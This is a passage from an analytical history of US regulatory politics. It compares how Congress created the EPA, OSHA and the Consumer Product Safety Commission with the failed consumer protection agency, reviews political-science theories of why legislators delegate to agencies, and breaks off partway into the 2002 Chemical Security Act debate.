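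The authority expired in April 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court decided INS v. Chadha, in which the House had voted on its own to cancel the immigration service's decision to let a foreign student stay in the country. The Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights unless both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president. Under that ruling, one chamber could not constitutionally veto a reorganization plan.

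Congress then passed a law confirming all the plans that had already taken effect, including the EPA's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025). Congress also revised the procedure in 1984, so that a plan needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. The new procedure kept limits on debate, but a plan now failed if Congress did not act. It was in force for about two months, and no president used it.

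Reagan, George W. Bush and Obama all asked for the authority back without success. In March 2025, a House committee approved another bill to revive it. The bill would let a president create, merge or abolish departments but would forbid any plan that increased the number of federal employees or total spending. A president could use it to shrink regulators but hardly to build a larger one.

### Workplace safety

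State legislatures had tried specific workplace safety rules long before 1970. Massachusetts required guards on belts, shafts and gears in 1877, and other states followed. MacLaury, the Labor Department's historian, reports in *The Job Safety Law of 1970* that legislatures had to keep amending these laws to cover new hazards. Wisconsin avoided this by having a permanent commission write safety regulations after hearing from employers and workers.

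Congress passed specific rules when a single hazard had a known remedy. In 1893 it banned a dangerous method of coupling railroad cars. In 1912 it put a prohibitive tax on matches made with white phosphorus, which destroyed match workers' jawbones. The Diamond Match Company agreed to let anyone use its patented substitute.

By the 1960s, the main workplace safety proposals let officials decide which hazards to regulate, and the debate was over which officials should decide. President Johnson's bill of January 1968 would have let the secretary of labor set and enforce standards for 50 million workers. Inspectors could have entered workplaces without notice, and violators would have faced fines, jail or the loss of government contracts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce led the opposition.

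The bill never reached a vote. MacLaury attributes this partly to the war in Vietnam, unrest in the cities and Johnson's decision not to run again. The Labor Department may also have hurt the bill's chances by publishing a booklet of gruesome accident photographs, many of which turned out to be 20 to 30 years old.

Nixon's August 1969 version gave a new five-member board power over standards and enforcement and left the Labor Department only the inspections. It punished only willful and flagrant violations and exempted small employers. The Chamber switched sides and endorsed federal regulation. MacLaury attributes this mainly to the board, but adds that the administration had consulted business and that business had come to see some law as inevitable.

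The unions, which had backed Johnson's bill, rejected Nixon's because of the board. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record in 1970 described such boards as "cumbersome, inefficient, and overly responsive to business pressures". Employers and unions fought as hard over the agency's structure as they might have over a list of rules. This counts against Lowi's idea that interest groups leave questions of structure to political parties.

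After the 1970 election, a Republican attempt to substitute Nixon's proposal fell two votes short in the Senate. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, then offered a compromise in which the secretary of labor would set the standards and a separate commission would hear appeals from employers who disputed a penalty. The Senate accepted it. The House passed a bill closer to Nixon's, but the liberal negotiators whom the committee chairmen had picked for the conference adopted the Senate text almost unchanged. Nixon signed the bill on December 29.

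Business did get some structural concessions. The review commission, a body outside the Labor Department, stood between the inspectors and the firms. The negotiators also dropped a clause that would have let the secretary close a plant when workers were in imminent danger. *A Short History of Private and Public Activities* records that OSHA adopted as its first rules safety standards that private groups had written by consensus.

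That last concession worked out badly for business, because advice that companies had helped write became binding law, and some of it was trivial. OSHA withdrew hundreds of these standards in 1978.

The Chamber called the Act "a substantial victory", and the head of the main union federation called it a long step towards safe workplaces. Both could claim success because the law gave unions the regulator they wanted and gave employers a check on it. The political scientist Terry Moe later used such bargains to argue that an agency's opponents help design it.

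### Product safety

Product safety moved from specific rules to a general agency within twenty years. *Regulation by the numbers* (Kelman, 1974) lists a series of laws, beginning in 1953, that covered flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors, household poisons and toys. Each law gave a federal agency power over one kind of product, so most products had no safety regulator.

In 1970 a national study commission estimated that consumer products were involved in 20 million injuries and 30,000 deaths a year, at a cost of more than $5.5 billion, according to a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. The study commission recommended one general law administered by an independent commission. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act in October 1972, creating a commission that could set mandatory standards for almost any household product.

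The specific laws had passed first, and more easily than a general regulator would have in 1953. They may also have made the agency easier to create, because they accustomed firms to federal safety rules and made it look arbitrary that some products were covered and others were not.

The drug industry, which preferred its existing regulator to an unfamiliar one, won the clearest concession. The Senate's version would have moved the regulation of food, drugs and cosmetics from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the new agency. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported that drug companies were working on the House version to keep their regulation at the FDA, and the final Act left it there.

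Manufacturers in general got two procedural protections. Before the commission could publish information that identified a company's product, it had to notify the company and let it comment. The commission also had to invite outsiders to offer to draft a standard, and it could generally write its own only if it accepted no offer. Trade associations and standards groups had the staff and test data for this work, though consumer groups could also apply.

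Industry made its largest gain in 1981, when Congress required the commission to rely on voluntary standards wherever these would adequately reduce the risk and firms were likely to follow them. *16 C.F.R. § 1031.2 Background* describes the commission's original authority to issue mandatory standards as broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the commission must defer in most cases to standards that private industry has largely written. As with the SEC after 1934, firms did best once public attention had moved elsewhere.

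### The consumer protection agency

The fourth proposal was for an agency that would have argued the consumer's side in other agencies' proceedings and in court. Its supporters believed that regulators heard from industry every day but rarely from consumers. The agency could not have set standards, licensed firms or imposed fines, and a White House memorandum describes it as "independent, nonregulatory" (Kendall, 1975, in *S. 200, The Senate Consumer Protection Act of 1975*).

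Congress considered the proposed consumer protection agency in five successive terms. The Heritage Foundation's *Consumer Protection Act* (1977) and the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* list most of the votes, and Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 747* lists the last one.

| Congress | House | Senate | What stopped the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | No floor vote | Passed, 74–4 | House Rules Committee |
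| 1971–72 | Passed, 344–44 | Cloture failed 47–29, 55–32 and 52–30 | Filibuster |
| 1973–74 | Passed | Cloture failed | Filibuster |
| 1975–76 | Passed, 208–199 | Passed, 61–28 | President Ford's threat of a veto |
| 1977–78 | Defeated, 189–227 | No floor vote | The House |

Until 1975 the consumer agency bill had majority support but was blocked at veto points. In 1972, when ending a Senate filibuster still took a two-thirds vote, the closest of three attempts fell three votes short. Nader (1972), in *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills*, blamed White House staff who lobbied senators alongside corporations.

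In 1974 the Chamber of Commerce and the Grocery Manufacturers Association concentrated on the few senators they needed to keep the filibuster going, according to Nader in *The Battle Over the Consumer Protection Agency*. He wrote afterwards that the filibuster survived by one vote, with 65 senators against it. In 1975 the Senate voted 71 to 27 to end debate, and passed the bill. By then its majority in the House had shrunk to nine votes, and with a veto likely, the two chambers never met to settle a common text.

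Jimmy Carter's election removed the threat of a veto, and supporters expected to win. The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress* describes a coalition of 95 consumer, labor, farm and business groups, backed by the president and the House Democratic leadership.

The opposition had grown too. The Chamber, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, treated the bill as a test of whether a representative was friendly to business. The Roundtable paid Leon Jaworski, a former Watergate prosecutor, to write a letter about it. In May 1977 the bill passed its House committee 22 to 21, after Vice President Mondale called Democrats that morning. The Harvard Crimson reported that some told him they would vote yes in committee as a favor to the party and no on the floor.

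On February 8, 1978, the House rejected the consumer agency bill by 227 to 189. In a message reproduced by Common Dreams (2023), the manufacturers' association told its members that business deserved "all the credit" for making the House see the dangers of a larger bureaucracy. Nader, in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency’s Defeat*, reported that House members did not object to the bill on its merits but could not afford to lose business contributions.

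Both had reasons to exaggerate the power of business lobbying, since the association wanted to impress its members and Nader wanted to discredit the vote. Rahall (1978), a statement by a West Virginia Democrat, suggests another explanation for the outcome. He called for government to be "better, not bigger" and asked why taxpayers should fund a new bureaucracy to do what existing agencies ought to be doing already. That argument can be made against any new agency, but it was harder to make against the EPA, which brought together existing staff, or a commission for products that nobody regulated.

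### Why three passed and one failed

The clearest comparison comes from October 1972, when Congress created a product safety commission that could ban goods and set binding standards, while a filibuster killed a proposed consumer advocacy agency that could only argue on consumers' behalf. Weaker agencies are therefore not always easier to pass.

One difference was what business expected to happen if it refused to compromise. In 1970 employers thought that some safety law was coming, so they bargained over its form. Product makers faced alarming injury figures and a growing number of separate statutes. But business did not face a stricter alternative to the proposed consumer protection agency. If the bill failed, firms would keep the regulators they knew, so they had no reason to settle for a weaker version.

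The advocate's lack of power also gave business little to bargain over. Firms facing a regulator could ask for a review commission, a role in drafting rules or an exemption. But the advocate's only function was to oppose them, so any concession that mattered to them would have defeated its purpose.

The proposed consumer agency's broad reach also gave more industries a reason to oppose it. Grocers, drug companies and airlines had different regulators and seldom needed to fight the same bill, but the agency could have appeared against all of them. Breadth alone would not have defeated the proposal, since OSHA also covered almost every industry. But unions had made workplace safety a priority and would have to live with the result every day, while few consumers would have noticed the agency's work.

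Each proposal's route to approval and its timing explain at least as much. The EPA needed only to avoid a majority voting against it, and under the same rule the consumer bill would probably have become law in 1970. The share of House members voting for the consumer bill fell from 89 percent in 1971 to 51 percent in 1975 and 45 percent in 1978, as suspicion of federal regulation spread. The other three agencies all existed by the end of 1972, so none of them needed the approval of the 1978 House.

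Carter then acted without Congress, ordering agencies in September 1979 to set up their own consumer programs and creating a council to coordinate them. The order left the job of representing consumers to the regulators that Nader had accused of neglecting them.

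## 1982 to 2010: Theories of why legislators create agencies

By 1980 Congress had been writing rules, creating agencies and mixing the two for nearly a century, and scholars began to look for a general explanation of how it chose. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, sorted the existing explanations into four kinds. Legislators may believe that agencies do the job better than courts, hold an ideology that favors administrators, want to escape the political and other burdens of regulating directly, or be unsure how regulation will turn out. Fiorina drew no firm conclusions, but theories built on the last two explanations bear most directly on whether an agency is easier to pass than a rule.

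The common explanation is that legislators create agencies because they lack time and expertise. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz (2015), in *Democratic Rulemaking*, report that federal agencies issued more than 2,800 final rules in 2013, while Congress enacted 72 public laws. Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson (1982), in *A Theory of Legislative Delegation*, accepted that delegation saves effort but doubted that this explains much. They argued that members of Congress put up with tedious detail when it helps a constituent, and that Congress would delegate everything if detail were the obstacle.

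### Credit and blame

Fiorina's model starts with a legislator who knows exactly whom a regulation will help and whom it will hurt. If she votes for a specific statute that courts enforce, both groups know whom to thank or blame. If an agency enforces the regulation, some of the credit and blame shifts to the agency. She prefers whichever arrangement leaves her with the better balance of credit over blame.

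Suppose a rule would bring a legislator 4 points of credit and 6 points of blame, a net loss of 2 points. If creating an agency instead leaves her with 70 percent of the credit (2.8) and 30 percent of the blame (1.8), she gains 1 point. She votes against the rule and for the agency, even if the two would do the same things to the same people. But if she keeps 40 percent of the credit (1.6) and 70 percent of the blame (4.2), she loses 2.6 points with the agency, more than with the rule.

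She therefore prefers an agency to a rule whenever it takes away more points of blame than of credit. She may still not vote for it, because doing nothing scores zero. If she kept half the credit and half the blame, she would score −1 with the agency, which is better than the rule but worse than no law.

The model predicts that legislators will write popular regulation into statutes to keep the credit, and let agencies handle regulation that hurts most districts. Fiorina concluded that wide support in Congress for a new agency "might make us suspicious" about how much good it will do.

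The choice also depends on which side is organized. An agency suits legislators when the winners are organized and the losers are not. An industry that gains from regulation knows which members voted for the agency and rewards them, while customers who pay higher prices may blame the agency or nobody. If the losers are organized and the winners scattered, the losers know who voted against them, so shifting blame to an agency doesn't work and a precise statute looks better.

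The record of the 1970s only partly fits this. Carmakers were an organized group facing a scattered public, and Congress wrote their emission limits into the Clean Air Act, as the model predicts. Manufacturers of household goods were in much the same position two years later, but Congress gave the product safety commission a broad mandate instead. Aranson and colleagues think Fiorina's prediction confuses how precise a law is with whether a court or an agency enforces it. An agency enforced the car limits even though they were precise.

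A more basic objection is that voters should see through the trick and punish a legislator for delegating. One answer, from the literature reviewed by de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, is that voters cannot tell whether she delegated for a good reason, such as the agency's expertise, or a bad one, such as corruption. Their review also cites research showing that even highly motivated citizens struggle to tell a statute from a regulation. But a voter who can't tell them apart may also blame the legislator for what the agency did. The theory depends on how much of the credit and blame legislators keep, which is hard to observe.

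Another reason for legislators to like agencies is that they can complain about them. Fiorina noted that an agency can withstand public anger better than most members of Congress can, and that a member can then earn gratitude by intervening on a constituent's behalf. He suggested that members might even gain from regulation that causes trouble. A court would be much less useful for this, because judges have secure jobs and no appropriations committee reviews their decisions each year.

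Stiglitz (2018), in *Delegating for Trust*, accepts that legislators delegate out of self-interest but takes a more favorable view of the result. Voters suspect legislators of working for special interests. An agency has to publish its proposals, answer comments and defend its reasons in court, so its decisions are more credible. Stiglitz contrasts the Banking Act of 1933, in which Congress largely set the separation of commercial from investment banking itself, with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which left much of that question to regulators. He doubts that a shortage of expertise explains the difference. But trust cannot fully explain Congress's choices either, because the Congress that separated the banks in 1933 refused a year later, under heavy lobbying, to separate brokers from dealers.

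### Delegation as a lottery

Fiorina's first model assumes that everyone knows who will win and lose. Aranson and colleagues point out that most agencies emerge from conflicts in which nobody knows this. Truckers and railroads may want opposite rules, two airlines may gain from different ones, and environmental groups may oppose power companies. A legislator with several of these groups in her district may not know what her constituents want, which group is stronger or what a rule would do to them. She can respond with an ambiguous law that hands the problem to an agency with little direction.

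Building on a second idea of Fiorina's, Aranson and colleagues compare a broad mandate to a lottery. In their example, Congress is choosing a limit on a pollutant between zero and 20 parts per billion. If it leaves the choice to an agency and every outcome is equally likely, the average limit is 10, the same as if Congress had set a limit of 10 itself. A "risk-acceptant" legislator, one who likes gambles, prefers the lottery. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle had proved in 1972 that if a majority are risk-acceptant, the lottery defeats the certain outcome in a majority vote.

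The argument depends on this preference for gambling. An environmental group that cares almost entirely about a complete ban might value a limit of zero at 100, a limit of 10 at 20 and a limit of 20 at 0. A manufacturer might value the same limits at 0, 20 and 100. A coin toss between the two extremes is worth 50 to each, and the certain compromise only 20, so both prefer the coin toss. If each valued the compromise at 80, both would prefer to have it in the statute.

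Economists usually assume that people dislike risk, but Aranson and colleagues give two reasons why this might not hold in politics. First, people with intense preferences often shape regulatory laws early on, and they may see a compromise as nearly as bad as defeat. Second, a firm that pays most of its compliance costs at the first step of regulation loses little more if the rules become strict. Both reasons are plausible for some groups, but neither shows that most legislators are comfortable with risk.

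Cautious legislators may delegate for other reasons. *The Delegation Lottery* (Vermeule 2006), a reply to the law professor Matthew Stephenson, describes Stephenson's model of a risk-averse legislator choosing between an agency and the courts. An agency tends to be consistent across issues but to change its decisions over time, while courts tend to be consistent over time but not across issues. In this model, risk aversion doesn't favor either one in general, because delegating to an agency spreads the legislator's risk over time and delegating to the courts spreads it across issues.

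Aranson and colleagues use the railroad law of 1887 as their historical example. Representative Dibble complained during the debate that some members would vote for the short-haul clause because they thought it meant one thing, and others because they thought it meant the opposite. Senate negotiators told members to work out for themselves how the courts would interpret "substantially similar" circumstances. Railroad executives thought the commission might turn out to be either friendly or hostile.

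This shows that ambiguity helps a bill pass, but it isn't good evidence that creating an agency does. Members were confused about the meaning of a prohibition that judges would interpret, so a vague rule can create a lottery without an agency. In 1980, Justice William Rehnquist described a similar ambiguity in the workplace safety law, calling its requirement that standards be feasible "a legislative mirage" that some members could see and others could not.

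Aranson and colleagues wanted courts to stop Congress from running these lotteries. They argued that if Congress had to be specific, any one of the opposed groups could probably defeat a statute it liked less than the status quo, and only laws with broad agreement would pass. Of these writers, they come closest to saying that a legislature can pass a bill creating an agency when it cannot pass a specific rule.

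### The opponent's arithmetic

Whether an industry opposes a new agency depends on what it expects the agency to do. Suppose a rule would certainly cost a firm 10, while an agency would have a 30 percent chance of imposing the same cost and would otherwise cost the firm 1 in paperwork. The agency's expected cost is 3.7 (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1). If a campaign to defeat either bill costs 5, the firm will fight the rule but not the agency.

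But an agency can also go further than the rule would have. If it has a 50 percent chance of imposing a cost of 25, and otherwise imposes a cost of 1, the average is 13, compared with 10 for the rule, and the firm fights the agency harder. The averages are equal when the chance of the cost of 25 is 37.5 percent. A cautious firm, or one that a cost of 25 would bankrupt, prefers the rule even when that chance is much lower.

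These comparisons leave out the option the firm probably likes best, which is no law at all. An agency that costs the firm 3.7 is better than a rule that costs it 10, but worse than no law. The firm gains by accepting the agency only if it thinks blocking it would leave more than a 37 percent chance of the rule being enacted. If the agency costs 13, the firm never gains by accepting it, even if blocking it would make the rule certain.

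This is a serious gap in the lottery theory. A group strong enough to defeat a specific statute can also defeat an agency, so it will accept the agency only if it prefers the lottery to the existing situation or expects something worse if it refuses. Business made the same calculation in the 1970s, when it bargained over workplace safety but refused any version of the consumer protection agency.

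A firm that expects to control an agency sees little risk in giving it a broad mandate. Croley (2000), in *Public Interested Regulation*, sets out the usual view behind this expectation, that legislators supply favorable regulation in return for money and votes and press agencies to deliver it. He then argues that agencies sometimes serve the general public over the strong opposition of organized industries. His case studies include the Environmental Protection Agency's standards for ozone and fine particles and the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco.

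The tobacco case is an example of the bad outcome in the lottery. In 1996 the FDA claimed power over cigarettes under a 1938 statute, although Congress had never explicitly authorized it to regulate them. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000. The episode gives industries reason to worry about general wording, but also some reason to think the courts will protect them.

### Protecting the bargain

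Legislators who vote for an agency take the risk that it won't carry out the deal they made. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), explain why Congress often can't correct an agency afterwards, even if it sees everything the agency does.

A simplified version uses a scale of strictness from 0 to 10. There is no law, so policy is at 0. The House would like 2, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own ideal. They agree on a law at 3, which all of them like better than 0. The agency then sets policy at 6, which leaves the House worse off than it was with no law. The House can't restore 3, because the Senate and the president both prefer 6 and either can block a new bill. No new bill can overturn an agency policy anywhere between 2 and 8, since any change would hurt either the House or the president.

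Threats to punish an agency afterward are therefore weak, so members protect themselves in advance. McCubbins and colleagues think a specific law protects members best if they can say exactly what they want. When the right policy depends on technical knowledge that keeps changing, members can't do that, so they use the agency's structure and procedures to "stack the deck" for the groups they want to win.

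The burden of proof is an example. A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, while for many chemicals the government had to prove danger before it could act. This gave chemical companies an advantage whenever the evidence was uncertain, without anyone having to write a rule in their favor. An agency's budget can also favor industry, because an agency that can't afford its own research depends on the facts that industry supplies. Requirements to give notice, hear evidence and explain decisions slow an agency down, which gives groups in the enacting coalition time to warn their allies before a policy changes. These groups also monitor the agency, so legislators don't have to.

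McCubbins and colleagues use the history of air pollution law as evidence. After the 1970 Clean Air Act, courts required the EPA to prevent significant deterioration of the air in places that were already clean. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the members of Congress who made the 1970 bargain had not anticipated this and could not undo it, because some of those who could block a correction liked the new policy. In 1977 Congress made the EPA keep a fuller written record and explain its reasons more clearly, to protect members against further surprises.

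This history fits the theory, but it covers only one field, and judges caused the surprise. It also shows that legislators can lose control of even a specific statute, since a court changed the effect of the 1970 Act, one of the more specific environmental laws.

This theory assumes that legislators dislike risk, which makes it hard to combine with the lottery theory, in which ambiguity makes a bill attractive. For McCubbins and colleagues, ambiguity is a problem that members have to fix with procedure before they will vote for the bill. Both could be true of different members, but a sponsor needs to know which kind she is dealing with, because vague wording may attract members who like risk and put off those who don't.

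David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) treats the choice as a version of a company's decision to make a part or buy it. Congress can make policy in its own committees, which takes time and may lead to bad bargains or poorly informed law. Or it can delegate to the executive, which knows more but may want something different. Members weigh these drawbacks, and the theory predicts that they will delegate more on complicated subjects and less when they distrust the president who will run the agency.

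Epstein and O'Halloran tested this on important laws passed after the Second World War. They found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when one party held Congress and the other held the White House. An agency may therefore be easy to pass under one president and hard under the next, even if industry's position stays the same. But they studied only laws that passed, so their results can't show how many bills failed because they granted too much power.

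### Opponents as designers

Terry Moe gave interest groups a much larger role. In his 1989 chapter on the politics of bureaucratic structure, he argued that these groups care about an agency's design because it determines what the agency can do. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, quotes his central claim as "Structural politics is interest group politics."

In Moe's account, the group that wins the fight to create an agency insulates it from future politicians, even friendly ones, because the group's opponents may take power later. It may write rigid instructions into the law, fill the agency with professionals who resist interference, limit the number of political appointees and send disputes to courts. These measures protect the agency but also make it slower and less flexible, so the group would have chosen a different design if it had cared only about performance.

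The losing side can usually block the bill, so it gets a say in the agency's structure. It asks for hearings, appeals, cost studies and chances to delay, and it wants politicians to be able to intervene in the agency. Moe thinks these concessions are meant to make the agency fail. Wikisum quotes him as saying that opposition groups "are dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy". The president then adds his own controls. Moe concludes that American agencies are badly organized because of how democratic politics works, not because of the bureaucrats.

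Moe's three cases are the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the EPA. He finds that both unions and business damaged OSHA's design. Unions, unsure about the future, insisted on awkward provisions that would force the agency to act, and business obtained a fragmented structure that split powers between separate bodies. The EPA became a mixture of what Congress and the president wanted, which in Moe's view matches nobody's idea of an effective agency.

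Moe's theory explains why the same industry may oppose an agency one year and accept it the next, as the Chamber of Commerce did with workplace safety once Nixon proposed a separate board. It also implies that a bill may pass easily because its opponents have already arranged for the agency to do little, so passage alone is not necessarily a success for its sponsor.

But "designed to fail" is too strong. The three agencies all issued rules that firms disliked, and opponents rarely got everything they asked for. Some of the procedures that Moe treats as sabotage, such as appeals, also protect people against official mistakes. Moe's cases are all agencies that Congress or the president created, which leaves out failed proposals like the consumer protection agency. Its opponents could have crippled the design, but they chose to kill the bill instead.

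Moe also expects opponents to keep trying to weaken an agency after it opens, and the winners of the original fight to keep defending it, though he thinks the first design choices last longest. That fits the product safety commission, since the industry it regulates won its largest concession nine years after the founding law.

### National security and the president

Moe built his theory on domestic regulation. In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Amy Zegart examined the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency and found interest groups weaker there than in domestic regulation. Few groups organize around intelligence or military planning, much of the information is secret, and members of Congress win few votes by working on the details. The main participants are presidents and the existing departments, which fight to keep their powers. The Navy, for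 example, resisted a merger of the armed services after the Second World War.

Structural reform may therefore avoid interest groups most easily on subjects that have few of them. This helps the case for a new agency only if its subject stays within national security, because once the agency starts to regulate companies, they have the same reasons to organize as any other industry. The agencies Zegart studied were also flawed from the start, because rival departments weakened their design, as opposing lobbies do in Moe's account.

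Presidents have a further advantage because they can create agencies without a vote. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) examines 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Congress created 180 by law. The executive branch created the other 245, or 58 percent, through department orders (172), executive orders (43) and reorganization plans (30). The count excludes advisory commissions and research institutions.

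Agencies created by the executive were smaller than those created by Congress and did not last as long. Their first budgets averaged $2.0 billion in 1992 dollars, compared with $4.1 billion for agencies Congress created, counting only agencies with their own line in the budget. Agencies created by law lasted 17.6 years on average, and those created by executive order lasted 8.8. Presidents also kept closer control of the executive's agencies. None of the agencies created by executive or department order had leaders with fixed terms, while about a third of those created by law did. Foreign affairs accounted for 37 percent of the agencies created by executive order and 20 percent of those created by law, which is consistent with Zegart's view that presidents dominate that field.

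Howell and Lewis then asked when presidents act alone. They measured how far apart the voting records of members of Congress were, both within each chamber and between the two, and treated a more divided Congress as weaker. The probability that a new agency would come from the executive was 10 to 18 percent higher when Congress was divided, depending on the measure. In their model, a divided Congress did not create noticeably fewer agencies by law. However, they had only 50 years of data, and a count of agencies does not measure how much power each one received.

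Surprisingly, they found that presidents created fewer agencies on their own when the other party controlled Congress, probably because Congress could refuse to fund them. In the model that covers both routes, Congress created more agencies by law in those years. This is compatible with Epstein and O'Halloran's finding, because a Congress that distrusts the president may set up its own agencies and give them less freedom.

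The Peace Corps shows how it can help a president to act before Congress does. When a 1960 bill proposed studying the idea, Republicans mocked it as a "juvenile experiment". Kennedy created the Corps by executive order in 1961, and by the time Congress formally took up the matter, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. Refusing to fund it then meant fighting the people who had come to depend on it. Agency budgets are also part of much larger spending bills, so members have to choose which items to contest. According to Howell and Lewis, overt fights over funding agencies created by presidents are rare, partly because presidents avoid creating ones that many members would refuse to pay for.

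A civil rights example is closer to regulation. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt created a Fair Employment Practices Commission by executive order to investigate racial discrimination in the defense industries. It could receive complaints but had no power to prosecute anyone. In 1942 Representative Vito Marcantonio proposed a bill to establish the commission by statute and let it order employers to stop discriminating, but the bill never left committee.

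Howell and Lewis conclude that the real alternative to the president's commission was no agency at all, which seems right for the 1940s. But later events count against the idea that agencies pass more easily than rules. Howell and Lewis list the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission among the later bodies that presidents created, although Congress set it up in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination in employment outright and let individuals enforce the ban in court, but Congress refused to give the commission the power to issue orders against employers, which Marcantonio had wanted.

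Howell also showed, in separate work, that a president sometimes gains by creating an agency he doesn't much want, if doing so undermines a bill in Congress for a stronger one. Supporters of regulation therefore can't assume that every new agency is a step toward it.

### Does structural reform cut across interest groups?

None of these writers states outright that structural reform passes more easily because it cuts across interest groups. Lowi comes closest in his 1972 essay, but he predicted only who would fight over a bill. Moe's view is nearly the opposite. The argument combines Fiorina's point about blame, Aranson and colleagues' point about uncertainty, and evidence from Moe and from McCubbins and colleagues that sponsors can win support through the details of an agency's design.

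It needs at least three conditions to work. The first is that firms are unsure whether the agency will act against them and think they could bear the worst it might do. The firm in the earlier example was equally uncertain about both agencies, but it fought the second because the bad outcome was so much worse. Senators who attacked the Federal Trade Commission's mandate in 1914 reacted to its broad wording in the same way.

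The groups must also be split by jurisdiction, so that each deals with a different regulator or cares about a different part of the bill. The plan that created the EPA moved pesticide regulation out of a department that farm groups knew, but it gave carmakers and sewage authorities no reason to join farm groups in opposing it. Without such a split, a broad agency unites its opponents, as the consumer protection agency did.

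Finally, the bill has to contain something for each group that could block it. This might be an appeals board, an exemption, a place in drafting standards or a larger role for a department the group favors. The 1972 product safety bill, for example, left drug companies under their old regulator, and it passed. Such concessions have limits, because each one takes away power that supporters wanted, and a group that likes the existing situation may not accept any concession.

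Even if a bill meets all three conditions, a group may prefer no law. The conditions lower resistance to a new agency, but the pressure to act has to come from something else, such as a disaster, a president or the threat of a stricter rule.

Bagley (2010) writes in *Agency Hygiene*, "Most of the time, structural reform will be a political nonstarter." Voters are unlikely to notice or care if Congress reorganizes an agency, so members gain little from it. Groups that benefit from the existing arrangement notice at once and use their money and staff to stop the change. In terms of Fiorina's model, the legislator gets little credit from the public and plenty of blame from organized opponents.

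Bagley was discussing agencies that industry has already captured, and a proposal for a new agency on a new subject faces fewer people with something to protect. But he also describes chances to create or reshape an agency as rare, so his doubts extend beyond captured agencies.

The record of reorganizations supports him. Government Executive (2011) reported, as President Obama began a plan to merge trade agencies, that attempts to close, merge or reorganize federal agencies have rarely succeeded because interest groups and their allies in Congress defend them. The reorganization plans of 1939 to 1980 did much better, but most of them took effect unless Congress acted to stop them. Parliamentary systems offer more opportunity for agency reform than the American system does, according to *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform* (Dommett and Skelcher, 2014).

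Creating a separate agency may be easier than merging old ones. Texas built up two dozen health and human services agencies. Governing reports that some existed to satisfy federal funding rules, while others began because narrow interest groups wanted their own agency. Each agency then had backers who resisted a merger.

The 1942 reorganization of the U.S. Department of Agriculture is a stronger example, because a powerful lobby wanted it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the department replaced bureaus that each handled a whole subject, as the Forest Service handles forests, with bureaus that each performed one function, such as research, across many subjects. People in a subject bureau have a concrete mission and tend to pursue it on their own initiative. The Foundation says the farm lobby had been planning since the 1920s to weaken that independence, and endorsed the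 change so that the bureaus would respond to farmers' organizations.

The evidence for the lobby's support is stronger than the evidence for its motive, and farm groups may also have thought the new structure was more efficient. Even so, the reform passed with the help of the interest group that stood to gain most. A structural bill that moves quickly with little opposition may have the backing of the people it is supposed to control, as the 1938 airline law did.

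To counter capture, Bagley wants Congress to create another new body, an office in the executive branch that would investigate whether industries have captured their regulators. Its job would be to "monitor and report, not to act or implement", and Congress would also create a procedure to push members into acting on its reports. Such an office would impose no costs on firms directly, so it ought to meet less resistance than an overhaul of the agencies themselves. But the industries that benefit most from capture would have good reason to oppose an office whose only purpose was to expose it.

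## 2001 to 2022: Homeland security and cybersecurity

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress could respond by requiring vulnerable businesses to protect themselves or by reorganizing the government. It considered both responses for chemical plants in 2002 and faced a similar choice over computer networks ten years later. Both times, the requirements for businesses failed and a reorganization passed, which fits the view that agencies are easier to pass than rules. But the reorganizations gave the government hardly any new power over those businesses, and Congress later granted some of that power by other means.

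### The Chemical Security Act

An attacker who blows up a tank of chlorine or a similar chemical at a plant can release a toxic cloud. Using worst-case estimates that companies had already given the EPA under laws on accidents, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Chemical Security Act of 2002* (2002) reported that releases at more than 100 plants could each threaten over a million people. No federal law required the plants to guard against sabotage.

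Jon Corzine, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a chemical security bill on October 31, 2001. Under the bill, the EPA would identify the most dangerous of about 15,000 sites. The owners of those sites would have to assess the sites' weaknesses, write a plan to reduce them, and send the assessment and the plan to the agency. The plans would have to cover safer technology where practicable, such as replacing a dangerous chemical with a milder one. The bill combined a specific duty with delegation to an existing agency and did not create a new one.

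The Bush administration sent nobody to the first hearing two weeks later, according to EHS Today's *Bush Administration Sits Out Debate On New Chemical Safety Rules* (2001), while Republican senators and the industry opposed the bill. The committee still approved it 19 to 0 on July 25, 2002. The unanimous vote was misleading because James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, voted yes on the understanding that the sponsors would negotiate with Republicans before taking the bill further. He had withdrawn an amendment that would have exempted firms following industry guidelines from many requirements.

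The industry's campaign began during the August recess. *Chemical Reaction* (2003), a report by Common Cause, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, describes a coalition of more than two dozen trade associations led by the American Chemistry Council. The coalition included oil companies, manufacturers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and farm groups joined in. These groups argued that the council's security code would work faster than federal rules. In its report on the bill that November, the Senate committee noted that the council represented only about a tenth of the plants that used large quantities of dangerous chemicals, and that nobody could enforce its code.

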